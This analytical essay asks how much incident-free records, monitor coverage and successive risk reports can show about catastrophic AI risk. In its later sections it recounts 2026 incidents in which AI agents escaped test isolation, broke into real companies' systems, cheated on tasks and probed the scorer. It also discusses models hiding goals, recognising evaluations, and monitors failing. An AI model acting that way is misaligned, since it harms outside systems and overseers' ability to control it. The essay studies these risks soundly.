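Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow should expect a cancelled collider rather than the repeated accidents in Moravec's story. Sandberg observes that refusing to fund an accelerator also prevents it from running, and is much more likely than a long series of accidents. Suppose governments cancel half of all such projects. Of 1,000 universes where the collider would be deadly, 500 never build it, and only four of the rest survive three attempts to start it. More than 99% of the surviving universes would therefore have no collider and no strange accidents. Sandberg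 concludes that the decision to fund the real collider is evidence against its being dangerous.

The debate also raised the question of whether people could use a deadly collider to their advantage. They might keep it ready and fire it only after some other catastrophe, such as an act of nuclear terrorism, so that survivors would almost always find that no such catastrophe had happened. Suppose the catastrophe strikes 100 worlds in 1,000, leaving them damaged and the other 900 unharmed. Firing the collider would destroy nearly all of the 100 damaged worlds, but there would still be only 900 unharmed ones. The average survivor would see a better history, even though the plan had prevented no catastrophes.

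### Disasters that need several failures at once

Many systems have more than one defence, and disaster follows only if all of them fail together. In another online debate, one participant claimed that the anthropic shadow reappears in such systems. The example used coins, but it also works with two safety devices. Each device is equally likely to be one that never fails or one that fails at random on half of all days, and disaster strikes if both fail on the same day. After ten days, according to the log, each device has failed at least once, but never on the same day as the other. Both are therefore unreliable, so the chance of disaster tomorrow is one in four, and the ten days without disaster do not lower it.

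This is correct, but it isn't an anthropic shadow. Another participant pointed out that the answer is the same if a joint failure gives someone a diamond instead of killing them. After ten days without a diamond, that person should still put the chance of getting one tomorrow at one in four. The days without a joint failure don't change the estimate because we already know from the log how each device behaves, and we assumed from the start that the two fail independently.

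The result changes if people can observe less. Before the first day, the chance of a joint failure is one in 16, or 6.25%. The table shows the chance after ten safe days, depending on what the survivors can observe.

| What survivors know after ten safe days | Chance of disaster on the next day |
|---|---|
| Only that there was no disaster | 0.5% |
| One device failed on five days; the other has no log | 0.8% |
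| Both devices failed, but on different days | 25% |

Defenders of the shadow would dispute the middle row. On each of the five days when the visible device failed, the hidden one must have held, or nobody would be there to read the log. A device that never fails would hold on all five days, and an unreliable one would do so one time in 32. By ordinary reasoning, the survivors should therefore favour a reliable hidden device over an unreliable one by 32 to 1, and everyone would accept those odds if a joint failure only flooded the basement. If the survivors took their survival as given, they would leave the odds even and put the chance of disaster at 12.5%, about 16 times the ordinary figure. This is the same disagreement about d, and adding a second device gives defenders no new argument for ignoring survival.

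Even the figure of 25% assumes that the devices fail independently. If people are unsure of this, they can learn something from the safe days. Suppose a hidden interlock might prevent the devices from failing together, while leaving the other three outcomes equally likely. Ten days without a joint failure favour the interlock by about 18 to 1. The same record is evidence against a common cause that makes the devices fail together on ordinary days. It is much weaker evidence against a common cause that operates only in a crisis, when the equipment is under strain and the crew is exhausted, unless one of the ten days was such a day.

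## Periods without serious incidents in advanced AI

People who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous often appeal to a track record. Some cite humanity's survival of every earlier danger, including nuclear weapons. Others cite AI systems themselves, which many people use every day without a catastrophe. Some writers dismiss humanity's survival as evidence because of the anthropic shadow. The shadow has much less bearing on the record of AI systems, because the main weaknesses of that record would be the same for an observer whose own survival was never at risk.

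### Earlier predictions of doom

*Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explicitly excluded new technologies from the limits on extinction risk they inferred from this. Other dangers that people have created are the closer comparison. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places the fear of AI in a long series of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. People expected nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming to do so, and civilisation is still here. The essay concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". Ryan Briggs had made a similar argument from the many failed prophecies that gods would end or transform the world.

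How much comfort this gives depends on which predictions one counts. Suppose every prediction has the same unknown chance of coming true, and an analyst starts with a flat prior. After four failures, a fifth prediction has a 1/6 chance of coming true, or about 17%, with a 95% upper bound of 45%. If she adds a thousand failed religious prophecies, the chance drops to about 0.1%. But she can add them only if she thinks a prophet's forecast is as likely to be right as an engineer's. And two of the four haven't clearly failed, since a nuclear war or severe warming could still happen.

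*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to Briggs, mentions two reasons to treat AI differently. The arguments about AI may be more sophisticated than those of earlier prophets, and people may have specific reasons to fear this technology. The writer prefers a third reply, the anthropic shadow. For all we know, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job", because anyone who checks a prediction of doom lives in a world that has not ended and so will always find that the prediction failed.

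This reply depends entirely on the anthropic shadow, and in the comments Toby Crisford repeated the objection from his example of the planet with a blue sky. One answer was a thought experiment in which many people flip a coin, and an assassin kills everyone about to get more heads than average and tells the survivors about it. The survivors should correct their estimates. If "average" means the number of heads expected from the coin's true bias, someone who survives 100 flips with 40 heads knows that the chance of heads is at least 40%. But the assassin has to know the true bias to choose her victims, whereas a volcano kills or spares people regardless of the long-run rate of eruptions.

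Even if the anthropic shadow argument were sound, it couldn't explain most of the failed predictions on Palladium's list. Famine from overpopulation, exhausted mines or poisoned rivers would have left billions of people alive to observe them. The failure of these predictions is therefore ordinary evidence against the people who made them, though it is weak evidence about a different technology.

Briggs answered that his main point was the resemblance between fears of AI and stories about a messiah, which he called at least an exceptional coincidence. He also relayed Jason Wagner's reading that the danger is real but so strange that people describe it with a familiar story. The resemblance is evidence about how people talk, and it would be stronger evidence about the danger if nobody had any other reason to expect danger.

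### Dangers that grow

A better reason not to take comfort is that the danger may be growing. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, but the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks critics of AI regulation make the same mistake when they note that people worried about systems trained with 10^23 computing operations, then 10^24, and now 10^25.

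This argument does not depend on the anthropic shadow, because the doctor is alive to record every outcome. It applies whenever a danger must appear at some level and becomes more likely as the level rises. The safe doses are still evidence. Suppose an analyst considers ten future levels of AI capability. She thinks there is a 50% chance that none of them is dangerous, and that if any is, the danger is equally likely to begin at each of the ten.

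| Levels passed safely | Chance that danger begins at a later level | Chance that it begins at the very next level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 38% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 29% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 17% | 8.3% |

Each level that AI passes safely makes it less likely that the danger will ever appear, but more likely that it will appear at the next level. An optimist and a cautious regulator can therefore cite the same record. The second effect requires the analyst to have a last level in mind. If she thought the danger might begin at any of thousands of levels, or didn't know how likely each was, passing a few safely could also lower her estimate for the next one.

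A warning that gave a low probability also loses little credibility when the event does not happen. Alexander compares a theory on which each new shipment of weapons to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike with a theory on which the chance is zero. If the two start out equally likely, three shipments without a strike reduce credence in the 2% theory only to 48.5%. Someone who had given a 90% chance each time would be almost completely discredited.

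Alexander accepts that some failed warnings should count against the person who made them. His example is a woman who says before every election that one party will abolish democracy if it wins. He sees no reason to think the chance rises with each election, so the more confident she was, the more credibility she should lose. The disagreement is over whether AI is more like the drug or the elections. Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. That supports the view that AI will become more dangerous, but an AI that can help terrorists may not be able to end civilisation.

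### Which AI disasters would leave a record

AI's track record is much shorter, and the anthropic shadow hides very little of it. The table lists harms in order of severity, with the share of the world's population that would survive to record each one.

| Harm | Example | People left to record it | What else could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A coding assistant deletes a user's files | Practically all | The user doesn't notice or doesn't report it |
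| Serious | An AI agent breaks into a company's computers | Practically all | The company keeps it secret |
| Mass casualties | Terrorists use AI to design a disease that kills a million people | 99.99% | Investigators never learn that AI was involved |
| Global catastrophe | One person in ten dies | 90% | Some evidence of the cause is lost |
| Near-extinction | 99 people in 100 die | 1% | Most archives and institutions are lost |
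| Extinction | Everyone dies | None | Nobody is left to hide it from |

The anthropic shadow fully hides only extinction. It would largely hide near-extinction only under the time-first rule, and only if many planets share the same risk. For every harm in the rows above near-extinction, the shadow makes almost no difference under any rule. If current AI systems readily caused disasters on the scale of a million deaths, people would probably have seen one by now. The shadow can't explain the absence of such disasters, because most people would survive to observe them.

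Some catastrophes can't be measured by deaths. If AI systems took permanent control and left people alive, there would be billions of witnesses, although the systems might control what people could find out. The anthropic shadow therefore doesn't explain why nobody has observed such a takeover.

Calling a period incident-free means only that no incidents of a stated severity occurred. In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems while trying to solve security exercises. The record therefore includes serious harm, though no mass casualties.

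### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose a model has completed a million tasks without a harmful failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably no higher than 3 in a million. At that rate, a billion further tasks would produce 3,000 failures. Quigley and colleagues recommend 2/(5n) as the best estimate of the rate after zero events in n trials, which would still imply 400 failures.

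The same arithmetic applies to years. To show with 95% confidence that catastrophes happen less than once a century, a developer would need to operate at the same scale for three centuries without one. Three years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of one a year, which is too high to be reassuring.

Engineers met this problem long before AI. Safety standards for airliners aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system in a billion hours of flight, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. In 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained why nobody can establish such a figure by testing alone. If an analyst starts with no information about the failure rate, and the software then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

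t / (t + s)

After a thousand failure-free hours, the software therefore has only an even chance of running another thousand without a failure. To be 99% confident about the next thousand hours, the analyst needs 99,000 failure-free hours. The formula also applies to tasks. After a million tasks without a failure, the chance of completing the next billion without one is about one in a thousand.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. Road accidents in the United States were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The company would probably have rewritten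 its software many times by then, so the first miles would be evidence about software no longer in use.

An analyst can do better if she has other evidence, such as a good understanding of how the system works. But she can rarely justify a complete prior distribution over failure rates. Strigini and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The analyst states only the beliefs she can defend, then assumes the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

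Suppose she is 90% confident that a model can never fail in a particular way, and has no opinion about the failure rate p if it can. After n clean tasks, the probability that it fails on the next one is

0.1 × p × (1 − p)^n / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)^n]

After n tasks without a failure, the worst case is a failure probability per task, p, of about 1/n. A much larger p would probably have caused a failure already, and a much smaller one will rarely cause one in future. Given her initial confidence, the probability of failure on the next task is then about 0.04/n, or 4 in 100 million after a million clean tasks. If she had started out only 50% confident, it would be about 28 in 100 million.

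The difference is much greater for long runs. After a million clean tasks, the analyst who started out 90% confident can be at least 90% sure that the next billion will all be clean, whereas the analyst with no information could be only 0.1% sure. Nearly all of the first analyst's confidence comes from the reasons she had before the first task, so the record won't persuade someone who disputes those reasons.

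### Missed failures and shared flaws

The calculations so far assume that people notice every failure. If they detect only a fraction d of failures, the probability of a record with no detected failures is (1 − d × p)^n, and the upper bound on p becomes 3/(d × n). If they detect one failure in ten, a million tasks with no detected failures bound the failure rate at 30 in a million instead of 3. A billion further tasks could then include 30,000 failures. If d might be close to zero, the record gives no useful bound.

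Two recent cases show how long a gap in detection can last. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which comments on a report of that name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, where it uses classifiers to block dangerous help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic unintentionally gave models internet access in 141,006 runs of an evaluation and found out only when it reviewed them later. Tasks that appear clean while a monitor isn't working add no evidence of safety, however many there are.

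A developer can estimate d by planting failures and counting how many its monitors catch. If they catch 90 out of 100, d is about 90% for failures of that kind, but it may be far lower for failures nobody thought to plant. The test also has to cover the whole system. In April 2026, Anthropic tested its monitoring of training runs this way. Three days after publishing the results, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it had tested one key component, not the full monitoring system.

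Copies of one model aren't independent trials. Suppose a model's million tasks fall into 1,000 types of situation, with 1,000 tasks in each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given type. The developer has then observed only 1,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the share of situations that cause a failure is 3 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than it would be if all million tasks were independent. Real models vary more than this, so the true loss of evidence is smaller, but nobody can work it out from the number of tasks alone.

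Shared flaws can also make failures happen at the same time. Suppose there are 3,000 failures in a billion tasks. People can repair the damage from each and learn from the early ones if the failures are spread across different years and companies. But if every copy of a model reacts badly to the same news event, all 3,000 may happen in one afternoon. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, and people can't tell from a clean record which to expect.

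### Dangers that would leave the record clean

More data can reduce these problems, but not when a dangerous model would produce the same clean record as a safe one. Suppose an analyst considers three hypotheses about a model equally likely, and the model then completes a million tasks without incident.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of a million clean tasks | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
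| The model is harmless at any level of capability | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| The model causes harm once in 100,000 tasks | 33% | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| Models like it become dangerous above a level that it has not reached | 33% | 100% | 50% |

The record nearly rules out the second hypothesis, and its credence shifts to the other two. A clean record has therefore made the analyst more confident that more capable models will be dangerous. Further clean tasks will not change the even odds between the two remaining hypotheses, because a clean result on each task is equally likely under both.

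This problem resembles the anthropic shadow because the danger leaves no trace in the record, but it does not depend on who survives. An engineer on Mars, who would survive a catastrophe on Earth, would face the same difficulty when reading the same logs. The remedies also differ. People can test the model in new conditions, examine how it works internally or build a slightly more capable one under careful control. These methods would not help if the only problem were that past catastrophes had left no witnesses.

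A model could also be dangerous now but act only when it expects to succeed. In a footnote to its first report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) granted that its recent models might have had dangerous goals but not believed that they had yet been in a situation where it made sense to act on them. In that case, their good behaviour after release would be no evidence against such goals. Anthropic dismissed the idea because models of that generation would have needed implausibly strong reasoning and situational awareness.

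Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives a further reason to doubt it. Anthropic thinks models are very unlikely to begin hiding such goals successfully without some intermediate failures that reveal them. If capability grows gradually, there should be a stage at which models are clever enough to try to hide a goal but not clever enough to do it well.

A clean record is evidence against a hidden dangerous goal only to the extent that developers would have noticed earlier models that had such a goal but hid it badly. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% credence to the hypothesis that a model is hiding a dangerous goal. If, on that hypothesis, developers had an 80% chance of detecting the goal in its predecessors, their clean record lowers her credence to about 2%. If each model is so much more capable than the last that the chance was only 20%, her credence falls only to about 8%.

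### Arguing from earlier models

Developers replace their leading models every few months, so each has only a short record when its successor arrives. They therefore assess a new model's risk partly from their experience with earlier ones.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would, of its own accord, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe, and called it very low but not fully negligible. The report was published with an internal review and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of its arguments was that if the tests before release had missed a dangerous tendency, the model would very likely have behaved in surprising ways once people were using it. Similar models had shown no clear shift in behaviour between testing and use, and Anthropic took "some assurance"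 from this.

After releasing Opus 4, Anthropic was surprised to find that the model was too ready to encourage users who seemed to have serious delusions. The first tests had been reassuring because Opus 4 rebutted delusions early in a conversation, but it did so less reliably in long conversations where the user kept insisting. Anthropic judged this irrelevant to sabotage, which seems fair, but it is still an example of a tendency that appeared only in conditions the first tests had barely covered.

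METR's review exposed a different weakness. Anthropic relied partly on reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. METR's questions uncovered internal miscommunications about how Anthropic had trained that reasoning. The training had put some pressure on the model that probably discouraged it from revealing harmful information there. This lowers d for anyone who uses the written reasoning to detect failures, and a longer record without incidents could not have revealed the problem.

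The argument was also out of date by the time Anthropic finished the report in October 2025. Anthropic did not think the report applied to its two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and had seen warning signs that these models could tell when they were being tested.

In February 2026, Anthropic applied the argument to Claude Opus 4.6. People had used its predecessor, Opus 4.5, widely enough and in important enough settings that Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs if the model had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals. Since Opus 4.6 had similar training and capabilities, Anthropic thought it was very unlikely to have such goals either. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 also lists experience with earlier models first among its reasons for expecting no such goals.

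Anthropic cautioned that "this is not a fully general form of argument" and that it can't show in advance that all future models will be safe. The argument requires a predecessor that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable, and no significant warning signs despite a real effort to find them. Even two nearly identical models could differ if someone had tampered with the training data of one.

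These limits matter because developers apply the argument repeatedly. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that one model is safe, and thinks each successor has a 97% chance of sharing whatever made its predecessor safe. Its confidence that the fifth successor is safe should then be only about 85%. Tests and experience with each model can restore the confidence, but then most of the support comes from this new evidence.

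Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues showed in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020) that it can be too optimistic to credit a new system with its predecessor's record, even if the new system is certain to be more reliable. For example, suppose an old AI model is equally likely to have no flaw or a flaw that causes harm in 10% of tasks. Developers then improve it so that the flaw, if it exists, causes harm in only 0.1% of tasks. Completing 1,000 tasks without harm would have practically ruled out the flaw in the old model. The new model has a 37% chance of doing this even with the flaw, so if it does, the developers should still give the flaw a probability of about 27%. Safety training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it also makes the remaining bad behaviour harder to find.

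Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, said "we accord less overall weight to this continuity argument than we have previously", because the gap in capability between this model and Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases. That is the right response to a larger step, by the reasoning about the awkward stage. Anthropic also had less confidence in its experiments with deliberately misaligned models (models trained to have goals their developers don't want), because those models were much less capable than Mythos Preview. It had seen rare cases in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview actively concealed what they were doing. It still rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

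By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", though no catastrophe had prompted the change. It again argued from earlier models trained in similar ways. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's individual claims still implied a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a similar admission about "Model 2", one of the models in the report. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of that model because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

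The August report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around human oversight. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He thinks it is probably true for now, and he agrees with the overall rating. But he objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with covert capabilities might recognise and pass. He also asks whether Anthropic would notice a problem, given the 141,006 runs it had to find in retrospect. For harmful behaviour that appears only in unusual contexts, he finds that the arguments rest mostly on Anthropic's experience.

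That experience may also become narrower, because Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 outside the company. In February it had relied on wide use of its earlier models and on internal and external researchers' efforts to find warning signs. If Anthropic uses Model 2's record as evidence about a successor, that record will come almost entirely from its own staff and monitors, and few outsiders will have had the chance to notice what they missed.

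## AI incidents and near misses as evidence about worse outcomes

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating computers themselves) broke into the systems of real companies. Nobody died, so the anthropic shadow doesn't hide these events, just as it doesn't hide the false alarms of the Cold War. An analyst estimating the chance of something far worse, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control, still has to decide how much she can learn from the 2026 break-ins.

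### The break-ins of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exchanged messages through a shared internal service and used it to reach the internet. On 11 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. By 19 July they also had full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. A model that OpenAI had built only for internal research was responsible for most of this.

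Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had been given impossible tasks. They had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected OpenAI's automated scorer to check how they got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

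Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and added a fourth in September. According to its September assessment, all four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

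### How far they were from catastrophe

Whether an incident was a near miss depends on the worse outcome being considered. The attack on Hugging Face was a near miss for a much larger theft, because the agents had collected credentials for databases and cloud services in four regions and could probably have taken far more if they had had a different aim.

All five incidents did harm, but none was a near miss for catastrophe, which would have required several further failures. The agents in OpenAI's evaluations would have needed an aim beyond passing a test, a way to keep running after OpenAI stopped the evaluations, and a way to turn their control of computers into deaths or lasting power over people before anyone could respond. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.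 Anthropic's incidents were even further from catastrophe. Each run involved a single model that kept working on its exercise, and Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide the evidence.

This judgement depends on the missing steps. The number of incidents alone would be very weak evidence. If every such break-in had a 45% chance of leading to catastrophe, five in a row would still end safely about one time in twenty.

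Estimating the chance of each missing step and multiplying can understate the risk of catastrophe if a single decision can disable several barriers. Suppose three barriers stand between a break-in and a catastrophe, and each fails independently one time in ten. All three then fail together one time in 1,000. If, one time in twenty, a single decision also switches off two of them, the chance that all three fail rises to about 1 in 170.

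Something like this happened at OpenAI, which had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal evaluations. The models ran without ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, and OpenAI later found that adding these could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. OpenAI also did not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anyone who had treated these two safeguards as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance that both would be missing.

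Developers can also rerun an AI incident by restarting the model from a chosen point in its transcript, whereas nobody can rerun September 1983 to see how often Stanislav Petrov would have reported an attack. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model that had stopped by itself, the model went on attacking in most of the reruns, and Anthropic concluded that the original ending may have been lucky. Counting the incident as one alarm that ended safely would have led to too low an estimate of the chance of escalation.

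Reruns can also show what an outcome depended on. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These results don't depend on anyone having survived the original incident.

### Months between event and disclosure

Most of these incidents became public long after they happened.

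| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026, and OpenAI's part in it on 21 July | 5 to 10 days |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet during training | 26 May 2026 | August 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude models attack outside systems in three incidents | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Up to 4 months |
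| An early Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January 2026 | September 2026 | About 8 months |

Hugging Face, the victim, made the quickest disclosure. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company did not yet know which model was responsible when it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July. Deliberate misuse is also disclosed in batches. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

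Such delays make recent months without reported incidents weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that 20% of the serious incidents from the latest month are public by now, 40% of those from the month before, and 60% of those from the month before that. Three months without a reported incident then count as only 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6, or 1.2, months of complete observation. If incidents happen once a month on average, the chance of hearing about none from those three months is e^(−1.2), or 30%. With immediate disclosure, it would be e^(−3), or 5%. Hearing about none is therefore only 3 times as likely at a rate of one incident a year as at one a month, instead of 16 times as likely.

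If those three months still look quiet a year later, they are much better evidence. Epidemiologists make a similar allowance for reporting delays when they estimate the size of an outbreak from the cases doctors have reported so far.

The delay is hard to estimate for the same reason. An incident from August 2026 that takes eight months to come to light can't appear on any list until April 2027. The known recent incidents are therefore the ones that surfaced quickly, and an analyst who measures delays from them will underestimate the delay.

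Disclosures also come in clusters, because one company's discovery prompts others to look. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found its first three incidents in a large review triggered by events at OpenAI. The sudden rise in reported incidents in the summer of 2026 is therefore partly due to more searching. Counting news reports doesn't solve this. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has a separate entry for Anthropic's risk report, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). The risk report cites earlier break-ins, so adding up the monitor's entries could count the same break-ins twice.

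Anthropic's search shows how incidents can be left out of the record. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked another set, which contained the January incident. Its staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

That is reassuring, though less than the size of the search suggests. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic already knew about these four, so they are a weak test of whether the search would find an unfamiliar kind of incident.

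A detection failure can raise a risk estimate even when nobody finds any harm. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers affected conversations with its contractors, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting responsible also turned off the logging of suspicious conversations. Anthropic later had a model scan the old transcripts, and staff who read a selection of the flagged ones found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February rating for this category of risk from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks similar unknown problems are more likely.

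Companies also withhold some of what they find. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review a draft of the company's August risk report. According to the review, which Anthropic published, the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment, and "the public record is poorer for its absence". OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster.

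None of these gaps is related to the survival of observers. Anthropic found its fourth incident by searching more widely, and it could still publish the one it redacted, so the remedies are better logs, wider searches and faster disclosure.

### Anthropic's changed rating

According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August risk report attributed the higher misalignment rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". The report covered events only up to 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

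In the alarm model used for nuclear near misses, incidents can change the estimated rate of alarms or the estimated chance that an alarm escalates. They can also make an analyst less sure of both estimates without changing them. The evidence from Anthropic is relevant to all three effects.

The incidents were only partly a surprise as evidence of how often alarms occur. In its April risk update, Anthropic had already described a willingness in its models to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but this had now affected real systems. The three incidents from the first search comprised six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated a badly configured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Both figures come from simulations,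 and Anthropic is unsure how far they apply elsewhere. The overall rate evidently depends on how often a developer puts a model in this situation, so the average from past runs could be badly wrong for a company that sets up its exercises differently.

After the new rating, Anthropic also changed its mind about how much harm such behaviour could cause. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the targets in their written reasoning as part of a simulation. By September, it had rerun the transcripts, examined the models' internal activity and concluded that this reasoning was biased towards whatever let the model continue. It now considered the incidents serious and thought that known kinds of misalignment could have worse consequences than it had believed.

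Anthropic said it gave the new rating because it had become less certain of its own arguments. This is hard to separate from new evidence, though The Next Web contrasts the two. Suppose a developer's safety argument implies a risk of 1 in 10,000 if it is sound, and the risk is 1 in 100 if it isn't. A developer who is 99% confident in the argument should estimate the risk at about 1 in 5,000. If its confidence falls to 95%, the estimate rises to about 1 in 1,700. The estimate triples even though the argument still implies 1 in 10,000, because the risk is 100 times higher if the argument is unsound.

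The disclosed incidents did not come close to a catastrophe, but they made one of the argument's premises less credible. Anthropic had been relying on pre-release tests, and those tests had not revealed that misalignment this severe was present.

It is harder to tell how much the incidents changed Anthropic's estimate. The review by Mythos 5 described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Mowshowitz also notes that the report rates one part of the total risk as "low". The total can't be lower than one of its parts, so "low" may have been the right rating on Anthropic's own arguments, regardless of what happened that summer.

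### Will there be a warning?

OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", meaning a failure serious enough to alert people and mild enough that they can still respond. Some people expect lesser failures like this to come before a catastrophe, while others think the worst failures may come without warning.

Ritika Verma and Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, treat lesser misbehaviour by AI as a possible sign of worse to come. Their paper, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), borrows a method from intelligence analysts, who list the signs of a coming attack and then watch for them. The paper's signs of a coming loss of control include deception and acquiring resources without authorisation. In April 2026, Verma and Tkeshelashvili found several of these signs in Anthropic's description of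 Mythos Preview, early versions of which had searched for credentials and given themselves extra permissions. In July, OpenAI's agents did both on a much larger scale.

The opposing view is that an AI system may hide dangerous goals until it is strong enough to succeed. Nick Bostrom named this scenario the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Industrial safety has had a similar dispute. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If all of them have the same causes, a company can prevent serious accidents by reducing minor ones. But at BP's refineries in the United States, personal injury rates had been falling before an explosion at Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken this decline for a sign that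 its processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a low injury rate showed little about the risk of an explosion.

The two views of AI make different predictions.

| What to look for | If lesser failures come first | If the worst failures come without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents as models become more capable | They become gradually more severe | They become rarer or stay minor until the catastrophe |
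| Attempts to deceive people | Clumsy attempts come before skilled ones | People see few failed attempts or none |
| A long quiet period | Evidence that repairs have worked | Little evidence either way |

The first view fits the course of the Hugging Face incident. An agent left its first message on 12 May, and others reached the internet on 26 May, gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June and overloaded it on 4 July. These lesser failures gave about two months' warning of the break-in, but people who saw some of them did too little. An internal team had noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, yet the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Lesser failures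 can help prevent worse ones only if somebody recognises them as warnings. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a model's activity after the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

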